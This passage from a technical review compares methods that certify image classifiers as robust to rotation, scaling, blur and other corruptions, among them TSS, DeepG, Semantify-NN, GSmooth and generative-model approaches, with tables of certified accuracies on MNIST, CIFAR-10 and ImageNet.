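The two errors combine like the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle, so the extra change can add little to the required radius. If M is 0.40, σ is 0.5, σ_b is 0.4 and b₀ is 0.2, the radius rises from 0.40 to 0.47. The proof also covers a small arbitrary pixel change of length r if M + r replaces M in the formula. Such a change might come from an attacker or from the difference between a real rotation and the mathematical one.

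### What the certificates achieve

The table shows the main results for rotation and scaling.

| Change | Collection | Range | Certified accuracy | TSS, unchanged images | TSS under adaptive attacks | Undefended network under adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | MNIST | ±50° | 97.4% | 99.4% | 98.2% | 11.0% |
| Rotation | CIFAR-10 | ±10° | 70.6% | 83.2% | 76.4% | 65.4% |
| Rotation | CIFAR-10 | ±30° | 63.6% | 82.6% | 69.4% | 21.4% |
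| Rotation | ImageNet | ±30° | 30.4% | 46.2% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Scaling | MNIST | ±30% | 97.2% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 89.2% |
| Scaling | CIFAR-10 | ±30% | 58.8% | 79.8% | 67.0% | 51.2% |
| Scaling | ImageNet | ±30% | 26.4% | 50.8% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

(A second table in the paper gives 99.0% certified accuracy for scaling on MNIST.)

The defence is clearly worthwhile on the two datasets of small images. For rotations of up to 30 degrees on CIFAR-10, its guaranteed accuracy is about three times the undefended network's accuracy under attack.

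On ImageNet, making a classifier provably robust to rotation greatly reduces its accuracy. The undefended network labelled 74.4% of unchanged images correctly, compared with 46.2% for the classifier built to withstand rotation. Under attack, the two were about equally accurate. For scaling, the undefended network was more accurate both on unchanged images and under attack, so a user who didn't need a proof would have no reason to choose the smoothed classifier.

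Li and colleagues say this is because a single rotation or scaling is too weak to fool even an undefended ImageNet model. That seems fair for scaling, but the rotation attack halved the undefended network's accuracy. The larger cause is probably the pixel noise. Smoothing over brightness reduced accuracy only slightly, but here the network has to recognise pictures under heavy random noise.

The defence looks better when the attacker can combine changes. With rotation of up to 30 degrees and a brightness change of up to 20%, the undefended network's accuracy on ImageNet fell to 21.2% under adaptive attacks, while the smoothed classifier's was 36.8%, with a certified accuracy of 26.8%. Allowing a further pixel change of length 0.05 lowered certified accuracy only to 26.6%. On CIFAR-10, the same addition lowered it more, from 61.4% to 55.2%.

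The amount of pixel noise matters much more for rotation than for brightness. Li and colleagues tested three levels on ImageNet, with the same ranges as above.

| Noise σ | Rotation, certified | Rotation, unchanged images | Scaling, certified | Scaling, unchanged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9.8% | 55.6% | 7.2% | 58.8% |
| 0.50 | 30.4% | 46.2% | 26.4% | 50.8% |
| 1.00 | 20.0% | 32.2% | 17.4% | 33.8% |

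To be certified, an image with interpolation error M needs a vote share above Φ(M/σ) at every sampled angle. If M is 0.6, the required share is 99.2% at σ = 0.25, 88.5% at σ = 0.5 and 72.6% at σ = 1. At σ = 0.25, no image with M above about 0.75 can be certified, because even 10,000 unanimous votes give a radius of about 3σ. At σ = 1, the loss of accuracy outweighs the benefit of the lower requirement, as it does with the strongest blur.

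Sampling more angles also relaxes the requirement. Doubling their number roughly halves M, which would allow lower noise and a more accurate classifier. But each additional angle needs its own vote, and the method is already slow. Certification usually took less than 100 seconds per image on MNIST, less than 200 on CIFAR-10 and about 200 to 2,000 on ImageNet, with one Tesla T4 graphics processor and a 24-core machine. At 2,000 seconds each, the 500 ImageNet test images would take more than eleven days.

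### Fischer and colleagues' three defences

Fischer and colleagues had published a different solution in 2020, which keeps the random rotations and adds Gaussian pixel noise as a second layer. The outer vote runs over copies of the image rotated by random angles. The classifier labels each copy by an inner vote over noisy versions of it, and this inner vote has its own L2 certificate.

Let E be an upper bound on the pixel difference between rotating the picture twice and rotating it once by the combined angle. (Fischer and colleagues call this difference the interpolation error, but it isn't the same quantity as M.) If the inner vote has a certified radius of at least E, it gives the twice-rotated and once-rotated pictures the same label, so the attacker's rotation and the random one can again be treated as a single rotation. The outer vote then certifies a range of angles by the usual formula,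 after a small amount is subtracted from the vote share to account for the chance that the inner step fails.

Everything depends on how one obtains E, and Fischer and colleagues offer three ways with three different guarantees.

The heuristic defence, BaseSPT, ignores the interpolation error and leaves out the inner vote. It therefore gives no certificate for interpolated rotations, though it is reasonable to expect the theorem to hold approximately, since its conditions are nearly met. BaseSPT is still a good practical defence, and it works with standard networks without further training. For each ImageNet picture, Fischer and colleagues tried 100 random rotations of up to 30 degrees and kept the most harmful. An ordinary network labelled 56% of the resulting pictures correctly, and the smoothed version 76%. On CIFAR-10, smoothing raised accuracy from 26% to 85%. These results may overstate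 the benefit, because both classifiers were tested on the same pictures, and an attack aimed at the smoothed version could have found worse angles.

**The distributional defence, DistSPT,** estimates E in advance from training images and uses the same value for every picture, so its guarantee applies to a random picture from the same source. Fischer and colleagues verified, with 99.9% confidence, that E is large enough for at least 99% of such pictures. For those, the certified angle is valid up to the usual sampling error. Nobody has checked that E is large enough for any particular picture, so the guarantee is adequate for estimating a classifier's accuracy over a test set but not for relying on a single decision.

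On CIFAR-10, the largest error across 1,000 training images was 0.51, and E was set to 0.77 to leave a safety margin. The smoothed classifier labelled 56% of test images correctly, with a median certified angle of about 25 degrees. On Restricted ImageNet, a ten-class version of ImageNet, accuracy was 73%, and at least half of the certified angles reached the full 30 degrees.

The individual defence, IndivSPT, is meant for a deployed system that receives a picture somebody may already have rotated by an unknown angle, and that has no access to the original. If the rotation was within the allowed range, the method proves that the received picture and the original get the same label.

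To do this, the method works out what the original could have been. Each pixel of the received picture is a weighted average of four original pixels. Since every original pixel lies between 0 and 1, each average limits the possible values of the four pixels in it. The method intersects the limits from all received pixels to get an interval for every original pixel, then repeats the calculation with these intervals to narrow them further. In an example where the rotation was between 23 and 26 degrees, one original pixel had to be between 0.73 and 1. The method then computes an E that is large enough for every original consistent with the intervals.

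Fischer and colleagues tested this on MNIST digits with rotations of up to 10 degrees. The classifier labelled 98% of the attacked images correctly, and the method certified 76% of those, taking about 46 seconds per image. The main paper reports no results for larger images, where the intervals can be too wide to be useful.

Fischer and colleagues objected that an early version of TSS requires the unaltered image. The TSS classifier can run on a rotated picture, but its certificate is computed from the original and covers rotations of that original. This establishes the classifier's guaranteed accuracy on a test set. It does not prove that the classifier gives a picture that arrives already rotated the same label as the original.

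### Why 16% and 30.4% on ImageNet are different claims

On ImageNet, Li and colleagues compare their certified accuracy of 30.4% with 16% for DistSPT, both for rotations of up to 30 degrees. The 16% comes from the supplement to Fischer and colleagues' paper. The main paper gives 23%, but that figure counts images certified to different angles, with a median of about 16 degrees.

The 16% holds only against random rotations, as Fischer and colleagues state. E should be the largest interpolation error over every angle the attacker might choose. Finding it on ImageNet took too much computation, so they used the largest error over ten randomly chosen angles instead. An attacker who searches for a bad angle might find one where the error exceeds E, and the proof would not apply. The 30.4% covers every angle in the range, and Li and colleagues computed the error bound separately for each test image.

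A complete calculation might also have given a figure close to 16%, since Fischer and colleagues report that the exact and random methods gave similar values where they could compare them. Part of the gap also comes from the networks. The base classifier in their main ImageNet test labelled only 32% of images correctly, so no method of proof could have certified much more than that. Fischer and colleagues conclude that the quality of the base classifier limits their results, not the size of the images.

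### Rotation results from 2026

Some newer methods prove robustness to rotation without random noise or voting. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) certified 65% of 100 CIFAR-10 images for rotations of up to 10 degrees, in about two seconds per image. This is lower than the 70.6% for TSS, but with only 100 images the margin of error is about nine points, and the networks differ. Of the images each classifier labelled correctly to begin with, the newer method certified 88% and TSS 85%.

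The largest dataset in that study was TinyImageNet, which has smaller images and fewer classes than ImageNet. The method certified 18 of 100 images for rotations of up to 5 degrees, on a network that had not been trained for geometric changes.

A case study in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) considers camera movements that change the image's perspective. The classifier decides whether a runway is visible to a landing aircraft, and was trained without a robustness objective. The method certified 16% of test images for camera shifts of 10 centimetres, but only 1% for rotations of one degree. The classifier may be more robust than these figures suggest, because a proof can fail even when no harmful shift or rotation exists.

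## Can a network be verified over a range of transformations without random noise?

Randomized smoothing requires only running the network many times and counting its predictions. A deterministic verifier uses the network's weights instead, and its proof has three steps.

1. Enclose every image that the transformation can produce, such as every rotation of x by 0 to 10 degrees, in a region that a computer can describe with simple limits.
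2. Carry those limits through the network, layer by layer, to get a lowest and a highest possible score for each class.
3. Check that the lowest score of the correct class is above the highest score of every other class.

If the check succeeds, the network correctly labels every image in the region, including every rotated image. A failed check is inconclusive because the region usually contains images that are not rotations of x, and the limits become looser as they pass through the network.

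### Boxes and sloping bounds on two pixels

Take an image with only two pixels, p and q, and suppose a bright edge moves from p to q as the image turns from 0 to 10 degrees. Let t be the fraction of the turn completed, so that it runs from 0 to 1, and let

p = 0.8 − 0.3t − 0.1t² and q = 0.2 + 0.3t + 0.1t².

In a simple example, an image of a panda rotates, and the value of pixel p falls from 0.8 to 0.4 while that of pixel q rises from 0.2 to 0.6. Their sum is always 1, so a classifier that outputs "panda" whenever p + q is above 0.9 is correct at every angle.

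The simplest region is a box, with p between 0.4 and 0.8 and q between 0.2 and 0.6. It includes the image p = 0.4, q = 0.2, which is dark in both pixels. No rotation produces that image, but the proof fails because its pixels sum to only 0.6.

Linear bounds preserve the dependence on the angle. At every t, p lies between 0.8 − 0.4t and 0.825 − 0.4t, and q lies between 0.175 + 0.4t and 0.2 + 0.4t. So their sum is at least 0.975, and the proof succeeds. This region still includes some impossible images, such as p = 0.8, q = 0.175, but its area is only about an eighth of the box's.

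Boxes also work if the verifier splits the range of angles into pieces and gives each piece its own box. With five pieces of 2 degrees each, p falls by at most 0.096 within a piece, so the sum is at least 0.904 in every box. A verifier can therefore use a few tight regions or many crude ones.

Verifiers also have to choose between speed and tightness when they bound the values inside the network. Interval bound propagation stores only a lowest and a highest value for each neuron, so it loses information about which neurons rise and fall together. Tools such as DeepPoly and CROWN store linear bounds, which are tighter but take longer to compute.

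### DeepG: sample first, then correct

Computing each pixel of a rotated image takes several operations, including finding the source point and interpolating between the pixels around it. A verifier that bounds each operation separately loses precision at every step. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) introduces DeepG, a system that avoids this by bounding the final pixel value directly as a function of the angle.

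For a lower bound, DeepG samples some angles and computes the pixel's value at each. It then uses linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the straight line that stays below all the samples with the smallest average gap. This line may still rise above the true curve between samples, so DeepG uses a Lipschitz constant to calculate a limit on how far, much as TSS does for the interpolation error. It keeps splitting the interval of angles where this limit is highest until the result is within a chosen tolerance, then lowers the line by that result. DeepG computes upper bounds the same way.

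The paper works through one pixel of a handwritten digit, for rotations of 0 to 45 degrees.

| Angle φ in radians | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.44 |

The best line below these five points is 1.07 − 0.90φ. The search for violations returns 0.08 with a tolerance of 0.02, so lowering the line by 0.10 gives the proven bound, 0.97 − 0.90φ.

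Bounding the whole transformation at once let DeepG certify many more images. For scaling by up to 4%, it certified 75% of images, compared with 23% for linear bounds applied operation by operation and none for interval bounds.

Published figures for DeepG on CIFAR-10 with rotations of up to 10 degrees range from 62.5% to 87.8%, although they may all describe one result. Balunović and colleagues took 100 test images, discarded those the network mislabelled without rotation, and certified 87.8% of the rest. That is 65% of all 100 images, the figure Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) give in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*. Li and colleagues, in the TSS paper, list 62.5%, which is 87.8% of the network's overall accuracy of 71.2%, so they may have converted the published figure instead of running DeepG again.

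For rotations of up to 30 degrees, Li and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 10.6% for DeepG and 63.6% for TSS. A wider range doesn't loosen DeepG's bounds as long as the pieces it is split into stay equally narrow, so DeepG's low figure may be largely due to the network or the settings.

Balunović and colleagues also tried 100 random transformations on each image. Their percentages can be used to calculate how many images were neither misclassified under the attack nor proved robust.

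| Change | Correct before the change, out of 100 | Attack succeeded | DeepG certified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 98 | 0 | 86 | 12 |
| MNIST, translation ±2 pixels in each direction | 100 | 1 | 77 | 22 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 74 | 8 | 65 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±2° and shearing ±2% | 72 | 4 | 39 | 29 |

For rotation alone on CIFAR-10, the proof was nearly as strong as possible for this network. Combined changes are harder to verify because the number of pieces multiplies. Splitting one parameter's range into 100 pieces takes 100 proofs, but doing the same for two parameters takes 10,000.

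### Semantify-NN: the transformation as extra layers

*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) turns the transformation into a small neural network and attaches it in front of the classifier. The input to the combined network is the transformation's parameter, such as the amount of brightening, and the image is a fixed part of the added layers. An existing verifier for small input changes can then handle one or two parameters instead of thousands of pixels.

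Brightness and contrast show how this works. Let z = (1 + c)x + b be the adjusted pixel value, with c the change in contrast and b the change in brightness. An image file cuts z off at 0 and 1. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which compute ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), and two of them reproduce the cutoff exactly:

clipped value = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1).

The proof therefore includes the cutoff at black and white that TSS leaves out.

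Colour changes also fit this form well. For a small CIFAR-10 network, converting a change of hue into separate limits on each pixel certified an average shift of only 0.4 degrees around the colour wheel. The extra layers raised this to 24 degrees, and splitting the range raised it to 108. A grid search found harmful shifts at 118 degrees on average, so the certified range could not have been much larger.

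Rotation is much harder to handle because each source pixel's weight is zero at most angles and rises and falls sharply over the few others. Mohapatra and colleagues found that they would need to split the range of angles into about 40,000 separate pieces for good results. They reduced the computation by letting many pieces share one set of linear bounds inside the network, but still computed each neuron's range separately for each piece.

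With this technique, the certified rotation for a traffic-sign classifier was 31.5 degrees, while grid search found failures at 33.4 degrees. For the small CIFAR-10 network, the corresponding angles were 10.7 and 30.8 degrees. These are averages over 200 images, so they aren't comparable with certified accuracies. They are also for targeted attacks, which aim at one randomly chosen wrong label, and ruling out one label is easier than ruling out all of them.

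Some splitting of the range is unavoidable for this kind of verifier. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that if one pass with shared linear bounds certifies a set of images, it also certifies every pixel-by-pixel mixture of them. Averaging a vertical stroke with the same stroke turned 90 degrees gives a cross. If the classifier rightly gives the cross a different label, no single pass can certify the whole 90-degree range, even if the classifier recognises the stroke at every angle.

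### Training a network so that the proof succeeds

A network can resist every attack tried on it and still be hard to verify. Balunović and colleagues trained several versions of an MNIST classifier and tested them on shifts of up to 2 pixels. Training on shifted digits cut the success rate of random attacks from 52% to 4%, but the DeepG verifier could certify only 46.5% of images. Adding adversarial pixel noise to the training raised the certified share to 77%. They argue that slack in the verifier's bounds affects the network like pixel noise, so a network that tolerates such noise is easier to certify.

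Yang and colleagues put the proof itself into the training. For each training image, they draw a random parameter θ, such as an angle, and consider a small interval around it. Interval bound propagation gives the worst-case scores over that interval, meaning the lowest score for the correct class and the highest for all the others. The network then learns to minimise

κ × (error on the image transformed by θ) + (1 − κ) × (error on the worst-case scores),

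where κ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between accuracy and provability. Because θ changes from one batch to the next, training eventually covers the whole range.

Training a network to be verifiable requires computing bounds at every training step, and DeepG would be far too slow for this. Yang and colleagues noticed that the interpolation weights depend on the angle and the image size but not on the picture, so a graphics processor can compute them once and apply them to a whole batch. Typically, more than 99% of the weights are zero and can be skipped.

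On CIFAR-10, the resulting network labelled 80.5% of unchanged images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 63.2% for rotations of up to 10 degrees. Its certified accuracy on DeepG's 100 images was also 65%, but certification took about half a second per image, so Yang and colleagues could certify all 10,000 test images. On MNIST with rotations of up to 30 degrees, certified accuracy was 94.2%.

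They also trained a network that predicts a steering angle from a road image. After ordinary training, the proof could only limit the angle to a 180-degree range for camera rotations of up to 2 degrees. After certified training, the guaranteed range was 5.4 degrees wide on average. Certified training also reduced the average steering error from 6.1 degrees to 5.4, though dropout, a common way to reduce overfitting, reduced it to 4.9. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) also deals with control from images and allows several objects in a scene to undergo different transformations.

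### Faster bounds for ordinary networks

The intervals that take little compute work well mainly on networks trained for them. Cohen and colleagues, the Airbus and ONERA team behind the 2026 rotation results, applied Yang and colleagues' verifier to the network from the DeepG experiments. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 levelled off at 23%, even when the rotation range was split into pieces as narrow as 0.000002 degrees. Their own tool, Super-DeepG, reached 65% with pieces of 1 degree.

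Super-DeepG computes the same kind of bounds as DeepG, but in a way that suits graphics processors. The best line below a set of samples must touch at least one of them, since otherwise the line could be higher. Super-DeepG therefore tries candidate lines through each sample in parallel, instead of using linear programming. It also replaces DeepG's step-by-step search for violations with a fixed grid of small intervals.

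In Cohen and colleagues' tests, this cut the time per CIFAR-10 image from DeepG's 2,390 seconds to 1.9 seconds. Part of the gain comes from hardware. DeepG ran on an older processor without a graphics card, and Yang and colleagues had timed it at 78 seconds on a better machine.

The extra speed makes it practical to use narrower pieces. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) had tightened DeepG's regions instead, and certified 91 of 100 MNIST images for rotations of up to 30 degrees using pieces of 6 degrees. Super-DeepG certified 86 with pieces of the same width and 98 with pieces of 1 degree. Those 98 were all the images the network had labelled correctly, so the 12 digits left undecided in the DeepG results were in fact robust.

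### Why large networks remain difficult

Narrower pieces make the region of images tighter, but the verifier still has to propagate it through the network, and the bounds loosen at each layer. Balunović and colleagues tested verification on two larger CIFAR-10 networks, for rotations of only 2 degrees either way. With about 312,000 neurons, verification took 528 seconds per image, including about 25 seconds to compute the region. With 558,000 neurons, it took 1,652 seconds. They had trained the larger network specifically to be verifiable, and its accuracy on unchanged images was only 40.2%.

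Accuracy on unchanged images also falls on TinyImageNet. For rotations of up to 5 degrees, Yang and colleagues' best network had a certified accuracy of 17.4%, but it labelled only 32.2% of unchanged images correctly. Cohen and colleagues' 18% came from a network without geometric training that labelled 59% of unchanged images correctly, so a user would gain little from the specialised network here.

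None of these proofs covers full-size ImageNet, where TSS certified 30.4% for rotations of up to 30 degrees. GeoRobust, the tool in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023), does run on ImageNet classifiers. It searches for the combination of geometric changes that harms the classifier most, using only the network's outputs and not its internal structure. In its tests, larger networks were more robust, and adding depth helped more than adding width. But GeoRobust only approximates the lower limit on the classifier's performance, so its results are better read as a thorough test than as certificates. Without a proven limit on how fast the outputs can change, this kind of search can't rule out a narrow failure between the points it tried.

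In return, deterministic proofs give a guarantee with no sampling error, on an ordinary network that needs one run per prediction. A smoothed classifier may need up to 10,000 runs, according to Yang and colleagues. They also object that smoothing can certify a range that contains a harmful change. This can happen, but the permitted error rate in TSS is 0.1% per image, much smaller than the differences in certified accuracy between methods. The objection matters most where a single false certificate could cause an accident, as in the aircraft-landing systems that Cohen and colleagues have in mind.

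## What can be certified when the corruption has no formula, such as snow or defocus?

The proofs described so far all start from a formula for the altered image, but snow has no such formula. Graphics software can add snow to a photograph, and a few lines of code can pixelate one, but neither provides an equation for how the image changes as the corruption gets slightly worse.

Researchers have replaced the missing formula with a network that imitates the corruption, a generative model that has learned the variation from examples, or a pair of text prompts. The proof covers the corrupted images that the replacement can produce. Whether it also covers real snow depends on how closely those images match real snow.

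### A network that imitates the corruption

Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, extended randomized smoothing to corruptions such as defocus blur and pixelation. They first train a surrogate model, a neural network that takes in a clean image x and a severity θ and outputs an imitation of the corrupted image. Its training images come from a program that corrupts pictures at random severities, so the corruption must already exist in software. The surrogate always has the form

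H(F₁(θ) + F₂(x)).

F₁ and F₂ are small networks that encode the severity and the image as two lists of numbers of equal length. H is a larger network that turns the sum of the two lists back into a picture. Hao and colleagues found that F₁ could be linear, F₁(θ) = A₁θ + b₁, without making the imitation worse.

The surrogate is part of GSmooth's finished classifier. To classify an image, GSmooth passes many copies of it through the surrogate, each with a random severity, and adds Gaussian noise to the sum before applying H. The base classifier then labels each resulting picture, and the most common label becomes the prediction.

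The sum makes a proof possible because it turns the attacker's action into a shift. When an attacker makes the corruption slightly more severe, the pixels may change in a complicated way, but once F₂ has encoded the picture, the change is a small vector added to the sum inside the surrogate. Shifting the classifier's own random severity θ would produce part of that vector, and shifting the centre of the Gaussian noise would produce the rest. The attacker has therefore shifted two Gaussian distributions by calculable amounts, so the usual argument about votes applies.

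The extra noise is essential because the attacker's vector can point anywhere in a space with as many dimensions as the image. A random severity is typically one number, so it can move the sum in only one direction. Adding noise in every dimension covers the other directions.

The coefficient M* limits how far the two distributions move per unit of added severity, with each shift measured in its own standard deviations:

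M* = the maximum over ξ of √(1/σ₁² + ‖J(ξ) − A₁‖²/σ₂²).

Here ξ is the attacker's severity, σ₁ is the standard deviation of the random severity, and σ₂ is that of the inner noise. J(ξ) is the rate at which the encoded picture changes as ξ rises. The difference between J(ξ) and A₁ measures how far the corruption is from being additive. If all the other votes go to one rival, the certified severity is

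R = Φ⁻¹(pA)/M*.

For an additive change the difference is zero, and the formula reduces to σ₁Φ⁻¹(pA), the same as for brightness. If instead σ₁ is 0.5, σ₂ is 0.2 and the largest difference is 0.3, M* rises from 2 to 2.5, and a 90% vote share certifies a severity of 0.51 instead of 0.64.

More inner noise lowers M* but makes the pictures harder to recognise. For one kind of blur on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy ranged from 16.1% to 48.4% across the sixteen combinations of noise levels that Hao and colleagues tried.

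### What GSmooth certified

The table gives the main results for four corruptions that none of the earlier methods in the comparison could certify. Rotational blur smears the picture in circles, as if the camera had turned during the exposure, and zoom blur smears it outwards from the centre.

| Corruption | Severity up to | CIFAR-10, certified | CIFAR-10, GSmooth under adaptive attacks | CIFAR-10, undefended network under adaptive attacks | CIFAR-100, certified |
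|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotational blur | 10 | 39.7% | 45.0% | 33.1% | 27.2% |
| Defocus blur | 5 | 25.0% | 25.5% | 16.6% | 13.1% |
| Zoom blur | 0.5 | 44.6% | not reported | not reported | 14.2% |
| Pixelate | 0.5 | 45.3% | 49.2% | 38.2% | 30.2% |

(CIFAR-100 images are the same size as those in CIFAR-10 but are divided into 100 classes.) Each corruption has its own severity scale, so the rows don't show which one is hardest to withstand. On MNIST, certified accuracy for the same four corruptions was between 87.1% and 95.9%.

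Attacks reduced the classifier's accuracy under defocus blur almost to the certified figure, so that figure is low because the classifier performs poorly under this much blur, not because the proof is loose. The classifier still does better than the undefended network.

GSmooth also works for changes that do have a formula, and its results there give some idea of how much certified accuracy it loses by being general. For rotations of up to 10 degrees on CIFAR-10, it certified 65.6% of images, compared with 70.6% for TSS. For scaling by up to 30%, GSmooth certified 54.3% and TSS 58.8%. Hao and colleagues suggest that TSS does better because Li and colleagues derived a more careful bound specifically for rotation.

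The paper opens with snow as an example but reports no certified accuracy for it. Snow is also harder to imitate than blur, because the flakes can be in different places even when the snow is equally heavy. A surrogate whose only parameter is severity can't capture this variation, since it produces only one picture for each image and severity.

### Two numbers that nobody has bounded

The certified severity is valid only if M* is at least as large as the true maximum. Hao and colleagues describe in an appendix how they compute M*. When the corruption has few parameters, they search the range of severities for the largest value. At each severity, they need the norm of a matrix too large to store, so they find it with an iterative optimiser.

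Both steps search for a maximum and can underestimate it but, apart from rounding errors, cannot overestimate it. An underestimate makes M* too small and the certified range too large. Li and colleagues' bound for rotation allows for what might happen between the sampled angles, but the GSmooth appendix has no similar allowance for severities.

The second number is the imitation error ε. A theorem in the paper assumes that the surrogate's picture is always within an L2 distance ε of the truly corrupted one, and that ε is small. The certified range for the real corruption is then greater than

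R(1 − Aε),

where A is a constant that depends on how steeply the surrogate's layers respond to their inputs. If Aε were 0.1, the range of 0.51 in the example above would shrink to 0.46.

Hao and colleagues say that their results include this correction and that its effect is negligible in practice, but they report no value for A or ε. The theorem shows that A exists but gives no formula for it. A valid ε must hold at every severity in the range, and testing the surrogate on sample pictures can't establish this.

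The percentages in the table are therefore estimates of certified accuracy. Upper bounds on M* and Aε would turn them into proofs about the real corruption. The results of the adaptive attacks are consistent with the estimates, since accuracy under attack stayed above the certified figure for every corruption in the table that the attacks covered.

### Following a line through a generative model

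A generative model turns a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image. The space of all possible codes is its latent space. An encoder finds a code for a given image. Moving the code gradually along a line often changes the image in a way people can recognise, such as turning a head, even though nobody could write down how each pixel changes.

Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, certify a classifier along such a line. Their classifier detects 40 attributes, such as "bald" or "young", in portraits of celebrities. They encode a portrait and its mirror image, then draw a straight line between the two codes. The images along this line ideally show the head turning from one side to the other, and none of the 40 attributes should change as it turns.

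The regions that deterministic verifiers usually use are useless here because they also include mixtures of the images, in this case two superimposed faces. Mohapatra and colleagues found the same problem with rotation. Mirman and colleagues tested several such verifiers, and none could prove anything.

Their tool, ApproxLine, follows the line itself through the network. A linear layer turns a line segment into another line segment. A ReLU unit bends the segment where the unit's input crosses zero, so ApproxLine splits it there. Splitting alone would be exact, but an image generator creates so many pieces that the computer often runs out of memory. ApproxLine therefore encloses groups of short neighbouring pieces in boxes, which loses a little precision.

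The tool also records how much of the original line each piece represents. In one example, it puts three pieces, each 20% of the line, in a single box, and a fourth piece makes up the other 40%. The label is provably correct everywhere in the box but not along the whole fourth piece, so at least 60% of the line is certified.

The generator and classifier together had nearly 100,000 neurons. For 100 pairs of portraits, ApproxLine's lower and upper bounds on the share of the line with the correct attribute differed on average by less than 0.002, and it took under 30 seconds. For one turning head, at least 32 of the 40 attributes provably stayed correct along the whole line with each of the four generators Mirman and colleagues tried. When they added a moustache to one portrait, 30 attributes provably stayed the same, but "No beard" held for only 83.522% to 83.528% of the line. The head-turning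 and moustache tests each used only one portrait, so they are weak evidence of how robust the classifier is in general.

A failed certificate is also ambiguous. If an attribute changes along the line, the classifier may have made a mistake, or the generator may have drawn a different person. Mirman and colleagues point out that one can use a trusted generator to check a classifier, or vice versa. If neither is trusted, the test shows only whether the two are consistent.

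### Learning weather from two collections of photographs

Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, argue that the images along a line between two codes may not show the intended change. For example, a line between the codes for two positions of a head may also change the person's gender, and a line between the codes for an image and the same image rotated by 30 degrees may pass through one rotated by 90 degrees.

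The GCERT framework retrains the generator so that moving along one direction in latent space changes only one feature of the picture (independence) and changes it gradually (continuity).

GCERT finds independent directions by calculating how small movements of the code change the image. It discards movements that have no visible effect and, from those that remain, chooses directions at right angles to each other. A generator of celebrity faces had about 35 such directions.

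To encourage continuity, the training procedure picks two codes and a random point on the line between them. It then penalises the generator if the image at that point is far from the corresponding blend of the images at the two codes. By itself, this penalty would favour the superimposed faces that Mirman and colleagues wanted to avoid, so the generator's original training objective has to keep the images realistic.

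Weather needs a slightly different generator. GCERT trains one network to add rain and another to remove it, using one set of photographs from sunny days and another from rainy days. The two sets don't have to show the same scenes, because the training only requires that adding rain and then removing it restores the original photograph. An extra input controls how much rain the first network adds. The same method would presumably work for snow, given a set of snowy photographs.

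Yuan and colleagues describe the certificates as sound and complete, provided the verifier is too. The line should include every altered image and no others. But they define an alteration as whatever the generator produces when the code moves in the chosen direction. The proof therefore covers generated rain, and real rain could look different.

They could check the generator only for geometric changes, where the correct result is easy to measure, and not for weather, where there is no correct result to compare with. They drew rectangles around the objects in generated images and tested whether the size, angle and position stayed within the expected range. All 10,000 checks succeeded. This is good evidence that the images don't change abruptly along the line, but it doesn't show that every real rotation has a counterpart on the line.

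GCERT also can't certify a change that the generator never saw in training. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that users retrain the generator with examples of any change that concerns them.

### Learning a region from pairs of images

One line in latent space covers one kind of change. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, instead learn a whole region of possible changes. Their generator g takes in the clean image x as well as a code z, and the set of altered images is

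S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ r}.

Because z can move in many directions, the set can contain several corruptions and mixtures of them.

The generator learns from pairs of images, each with one clean and one altered image. For CIFAR-10, a program can create the altered image. For lighting changes, Wong and Kolter instead used photographs of the same scenes under different lights. Pairs for snow would have to show the same street with and without it, which would be much harder to gather than GCERT's two separate collections.

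Existing defences can then use the learned set in place of a formula. For example, Wong and Kolter combine it with randomized smoothing to certify robustness to changes in lighting.

They also measure how well the set represents reality by recording the distance from each altered image to the closest image they can find in the set. They prove that this distance is small if the generator's training loss is low enough, although the ideal values in the theorem may be impossible to reach in practice.

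For the CIFAR-10 corruptions, the measured error was 0.005. If this is the mean squared error on a scale from 0 to 1, a typical pixel value is off by about 0.07, or 18 levels out of 255. Over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, that is an L2 distance of about 3.9. Smoothing with pixel noise of σ = 0.5 can't certify a radius above 1.9, so it couldn't cover this distance. The classifier might give the same label to every image in the learned set and still give a different one to the real corrupted image.

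### Naming the change in words

*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't require collecting images of the variation. (This is a different group from the Yang and colleagues who trained networks to be verifiable.) A vision-language model such as OpenAI's CLIP converts both images and text into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that can be treated as vectors of length 1. To classify a photograph, the model compares the photograph's embedding with those of prompts such as "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of a samosa", and picks the class with the highest cosine similarity, which means the smallest angle between the two vectors.

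Suppose somebody wants to know whether a gyoza, a kind of dumpling, would keep its label if it were more triangular. The user supplies a prompt for gyoza and another for triangular gyoza. The embeddings of the two prompts define a plane, which Yang and colleagues call the semantic plane. They split the image's embedding into a part that lies in this plane and a remainder z⊥ at right angles to it. Then they rotate the first part towards the target and leave the remainder alone:

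γ(φ) = r(cos φ e₁ + sin φ e₂) + z⊥.

Here e₁ and e₂ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 in the plane, r is the length of the part being rotated, and φ is the angle. The embedding moves along an arc and keeps a length of 1.

The difference in score between any two classes along this arc has the form

A cos φ + B sin φ + C,

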